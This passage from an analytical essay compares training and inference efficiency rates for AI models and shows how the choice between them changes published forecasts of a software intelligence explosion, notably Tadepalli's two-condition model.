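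ShuffleNet's 5.5-fold reduction in compute per pass is also well short of the 18-fold inference gain in the other comparison. The 18-fold figure probably belongs to a smaller version of ShuffleNet that was trained for longer. If so, no single classifier achieved both gains, and the two rates were similar only because Hernandez and Brown picked the best classifier for each purpose.

The training figure also depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

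Hernandez and Brown focused on training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems cost to run. They used the training rate to estimate how much effective compute had grown in the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by the 25-fold gain in training efficiency to get 7.5 million-fold. This calculation doesn't include running costs. In a blog post on the same work, OpenAI says that inference gains matter mostly for their economic effects and not for future research, whereas cheaper training lets researchers run more experiments for the same time and money.

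That was reasonable while people did all the research. Once AI systems do part of it, cheaper running means more research labour from the same chips. (Reinforcement learning has weakened the distinction too, because models now generate much of their own training data.)

### Checking the square-root rule against measured rates

Gundlach and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of the running rate for language models. They inferred a 3.2-fold yearly fall from prices on the science test GPQA Diamond, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The table shows the running rates that the square-root rule predicts from several estimates of the training rate.

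| Estimate of training efficiency | Yearly training gain | Predicted yearly running gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining loss | 2.7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, benchmark scores | 6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Anson Ho's guess, with post-training | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Scher's median for catch-up progress | 16-fold | 4-fold |

(The 2.7 comes from a halving time of 8.4 months, slightly longer than the rounded figure of 8.)

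Ho's guess of 10-fold best fits the measured gain in inference efficiency, but nobody has measured the 10-fold rate directly, and choosing it because it makes the rule work would be circular.

The price data also can't show which prediction in the table is right, because the 90 per cent interval for the rate of progress in inference efficiency, 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, includes all of them. A 3.2-fold gain in inference efficiency implies a gain of about 10-fold in training efficiency, with an interval from 2.4-fold to 46-fold.

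An exact match would count against the rule, because prices also reflect overtraining, distillation, quantisation and better serving, which the rule doesn't cover. Overtraining alone may have cut running compute 1.5-fold a year. With a training gain of 10-fold, the rule and overtraining together should have produced a yearly fall of 4.7-fold, before counting the other methods. With a training gain of 2.7-fold, they give 2.5-fold, which leaves a factor of 1.3 for everything else. The lowest training estimate therefore fits the prices better than it first appears to, although many combinations would fit with inputs this uncertain.

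The 2.7-fold estimate is also based on pretraining loss from 2012 to 2023, while the price-based one uses test scores from April 2024 to November 2025, by which time post-training had become much more important. Better post-training can raise a small model's score without lowering its pretraining loss, which makes a given score cheaper but doesn't affect the 2.7-fold estimate. A fair comparison of the two rates would use one set of models and one benchmark, and count the operations needed for training and for each task.

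### Why an intelligence explosion depends on both rates

The choice of rate matters most in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems do AI research, the improved software makes them better or more numerous researchers, and progress keeps accelerating with no additional chips. Training efficiency determines how good a model a company can train on its chips, while inference efficiency determines how many copies the same chips can run, and so how many automated researchers the company has.

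Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in the Forethought report that derived the square-root rule, estimate that the chips used to train a leading model of early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The rules of 6ND for training and 2N per token for running lead to a similar figure:

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (tokens per second per copy × seconds of training)

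The chips used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days could run about 400,000 copies of it, with each copy writing 13 tokens a second. The true number would be lower, since chips do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training. If better methods halved the compute per token, the same chips could run 800,000 copies.

A company can use a gain in training efficiency to run more AI researchers or more capable ones. Under the square-root rule, a fourfold gain would let it train an equally capable model that takes half as much compute to run, so it could run twice as many copies. Or it could keep the model the same size and run the same number of more capable copies. Eth and Davidson point out that forecasters can't count the whole gain towards both.

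Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the last. Suppose AI systems do all the research and only their inference efficiency improves. If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research leaves four times as many AI researchers to do twice the work, so the next doubling takes half as long. If r is 0.5, there are 1.4 times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

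### Three conversions of the same training rate

Eth and Davidson had two main estimates of how fast AI software was improving for language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months. An informal analysis of prices found that the number of tokens a dollar could buy, at equal performance, had doubled every 3.6 months since November 2021, which Eth and Davidson rounded to 4. They thought the training estimate was too slow, because it left out post-training, and the price estimate too fast, because it included cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins. They took the midpoint and assumed that training and inference efficiency both doubled every 6 months, a fourfold gain each year.

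These were measurements of different quantities, whereas averaging makes sense for two imprecise measurements of the same one. Taken at face value, they mean that training efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year and running efficiency 8-fold. Eth and Davidson treated the two as similar partly because of Hernandez and Brown's doubling times of 15 and 16 months, and partly because they thought that methods favouring training roughly balance those favouring running. Their guess has held up fairly well for running costs. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a rate of 3.2-fold a year, or a doubling about every 7 months, though the interval is wide.

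Their evidence on returns has the same gap. Their best estimate was 1.4, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.8 to 2.4, based on the efficiency of *training* image classifiers. They acknowledge that a return above 1 on training efficiency isn't the condition for an explosion in their simple model, because that condition concerns the return on running efficiency.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, infer from the Chinchilla results that a fourfold gain in training efficiency improves running efficiency between twofold and fourfold. Applied to the return of 1.4, that gives a range of 0.7 to 1.4, from which they choose about 1. They then raise this estimate to between 1 and 2 to allow for methods that mainly improve running efficiency, such as distillation, pruning, quantisation, reuse of cached results and sending easy tasks to smaller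 models. The size of that increase is their judgement and is not based on a measured rate.

For their main forecast, Davidson and Houlden use a broader unit, counting software as having doubled whenever an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling the effective compute used to train a model is worth about 1.7 such doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on 2, so a doubling of training efficiency every 6 months becomes a doubling of software every 3 months.

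The same training rate can thus lead to three very different rates of progress:

- 12 months per doubling, or 2-fold a year, if running compute follows the square-root rule
- 6 months, or 4-fold a year, if running compute falls as fast as training compute
- 3 months, or 16-fold a year, if better models count as extra researchers

None of these is a mistake, since they answer different questions. But a reader who sees only "software doubles every 3 months" could easily mistake it for the rate at which running costs fall, and so overestimate the number of AI researchers eightfold after one year.

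Davidson and Houlden also use Hernandez and Brown's result to adjust their estimate of returns. Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months, while Epoch AI found that it halved every 9. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to scale, because OpenAI held the level of ability fixed, while Epoch AI's figure included methods that researchers had discovered only by working with ever more compute. That source of progress would end with a fixed stock of chips, so they multiply their estimate by 9/16, which lowers it from 3 to 1.7. This is a large correction to base on two studies that also differed in other ways. After a further reduction for ideas getting harder to find, their central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. On these assumptions, they put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year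 at about 60 per cent.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, an economist writing in October 2026, objects to combining the number and quality of AI researchers in one unit, because this implies that enough first-year students can always replace one outstanding scientist. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output on those tasks per unit of compute used to run the AI. Doing an already automated task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity can replace each other within a single task.

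The numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed. Research requires many different tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The parameter σ measures how well it does so, with 0 meaning not at all, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. Two ceilings follow:

- research output ≤ human researchers + the number of researchers the AI systems are equivalent to
- research output ≤ human researchers ÷ (1 − automated share)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

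Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of 50 more. If the AI systems become more capable but not more efficient, they can take on more of the tasks, but the same compute is divided among more tasks, so total output can't exceed that of 150 researchers.

If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the people become the bottleneck. With half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour could raise output only to 5.9 times what the 100 people would produce alone. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the parts of a process that don't improve come to dominate its cost.

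For progress to accelerate, both ceilings have to rise faster than ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns, which must both be greater than 1:

- efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input
- capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly multiple, so a 3.2-fold gain is a rate of 1.17. For research input, Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies since late 2022, which is about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86.

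Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software and the rest to more training compute. METR's records of how long people took on 96 tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work left to humans. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

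The model's efficiency input is the rate at which the compute needed to run AI falls. Tadepalli sets this rate by giving half the weight to the price-based estimate and half to three estimates based on training.

| Estimate | Weight | Yearly log rate | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost, from prices on GPQA Diamond | 1/2 | 1.17 | 3.2-fold |
| Training compute, language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 2.7-fold |
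| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 1.1-fold |
| Training compute, image recognition | 1/6 | 0.92 | 2.5-fold |

The weighted average is 0.92. Dividing it by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions therefore hold at the central estimates, but the efficiency condition holds only narrowly.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, the capability condition alone in 37 per cent, the efficiency condition alone in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and come from past AI development. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency returns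 were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of draws.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

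### How the choice of proxy changes the result

Tadepalli averages in the three training rates without converting them, and takes the closeness of 3.2-fold and 2.7-fold as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. Under the square-root rule they don't agree, because a training gain of 2.7-fold should produce a running gain of only 1.6-fold. Taking the square root halves the rate on a log scale. The table shows each rate divided by 0.86, with and without this halving. Values above 1 meet the efficiency condition.

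| Basis for the efficiency rate | Returns without conversion | Returns with training rates halved |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost only | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Language-model training, 2.7-fold | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| Image-recognition training, 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Language-model training, 6-fold | 2.08 | 1.04 |
| Language-model training, 10-fold | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 1.07 | 0.87 |

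The condition holds if running efficiency improves by more than about 2.4-fold a year, the rate at which the companies' staff has grown. Under the square-root rule, this would require training efficiency to improve more than 5.6-fold a year. Some published estimates are above that figure and others are below it.

Halving only the three training rates in Tadepalli's average lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.87. If the spread of inputs stayed the same, the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition would fall from 56 per cent to roughly 38 per cent, and the share with an explosion would fall from about a half to about a third.

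The training rates could arguably be left as they are, because inference-only gains also lower running costs and might offset the reduction from taking the square root. If the two rates really are similar, these gains must offset it. But this assumes the gains are large enough, and half the weight in the average depends on that assumption.

The price-based estimate may be too high for this purpose, because part of the fall in prices came from overtraining. With a fixed stock of chips, a company could overtrain more only by taking compute from something else. If overtraining accounted for a factor of 1.5 in the 3.2-fold yearly gain, the remaining gain would be about 2.1-fold and the efficiency returns would be 0.89.

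The lowest of the four estimates also has a large effect. It covers only the training gains that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found to be the same at every scale, and excludes the switch to transformers and the rebalancing of parameters and data. If it were dropped and its weight shared between the other two training estimates, the returns would be 1.24. But it is arguably the most relevant of the three training estimates, because gains that come from growing budgets would stop if compute stopped growing.

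The growth of research input is uncertain too. Tadepalli's range for it is 0.64 to 1.15. The low end would raise the central estimate of 1.07 to 1.44, and the high end would lower it to 0.80. The data also cover different periods. All three training estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012, but the staff figures begin in late 2022, after the release of ChatGPT. If research staff grew more slowly during that decade, dividing by the recent growth rate understates the returns calculated from the training estimates.

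These differences affect the policy advice that follows from the model. Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to rule out an explosion could cap efficiency progress so that returns never exceed 1. If returns are 1.07, the cap would have to lower them by about 6 per cent. If they are 1.36, it would have to lower them by 26 per cent, and if they are 0.87, no cap would be needed.

### Experiments and other limits of the model

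Tadepalli's model could overstate the likelihood of an explosion for two reasons. It sets no limit on how efficient software can become, whereas Davidson and Houlden assume that progress slows as it nears a ceiling. Its capability estimate also relies on extrapolation for long research projects, because the data contain no measured task longer than 18.5 hours. The model could also understate the likelihood, because the human share of tasks never reaches zero and the model therefore can't describe fully automated research. It would count an AI system that chose research directions better than any human only as more efficient at that task.

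The most serious omission is compute for experiments. In the model, chips only run AI researchers, but real researchers also need chips to test their ideas and train each new model. Tadepalli calls compute for experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, not a full account of compute.

Evidence on how far labour can replace this compute is mixed. Tadepalli cites a study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that estimated how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for research compute. They found that the two were good substitutes when they counted all research compute, but found no substitution when they counted the compute needed for experiments near the size of the largest models. If the second result is right, a company with ten times as many AI researchers and the same chips would make little extra progress.

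Eth and Davidson give some reasons to think that the need for experiments would not necessarily stop an explosion. Better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also be informative about large models. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson still lowered their estimate of returns from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. The low end applies if progress requires large experiments.

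Training efficiency would then matter in its own right, not only as a stand-in for inference efficiency. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a year. If its models need half as much compute to run but the same amount to train, it can have twice as many AI researchers but still run only 100 experiments. If training needs half as much compute, it can run 200. Training each new generation of models raises a similar problem, because training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up. Davidson and Houlden modelled this by assuming that each time the pace of progress doubles, one extra doubling of software is used to halve training time, and their results hardly changed. Their adjustment requires more efficient training, which more efficient inference alone would not provide.
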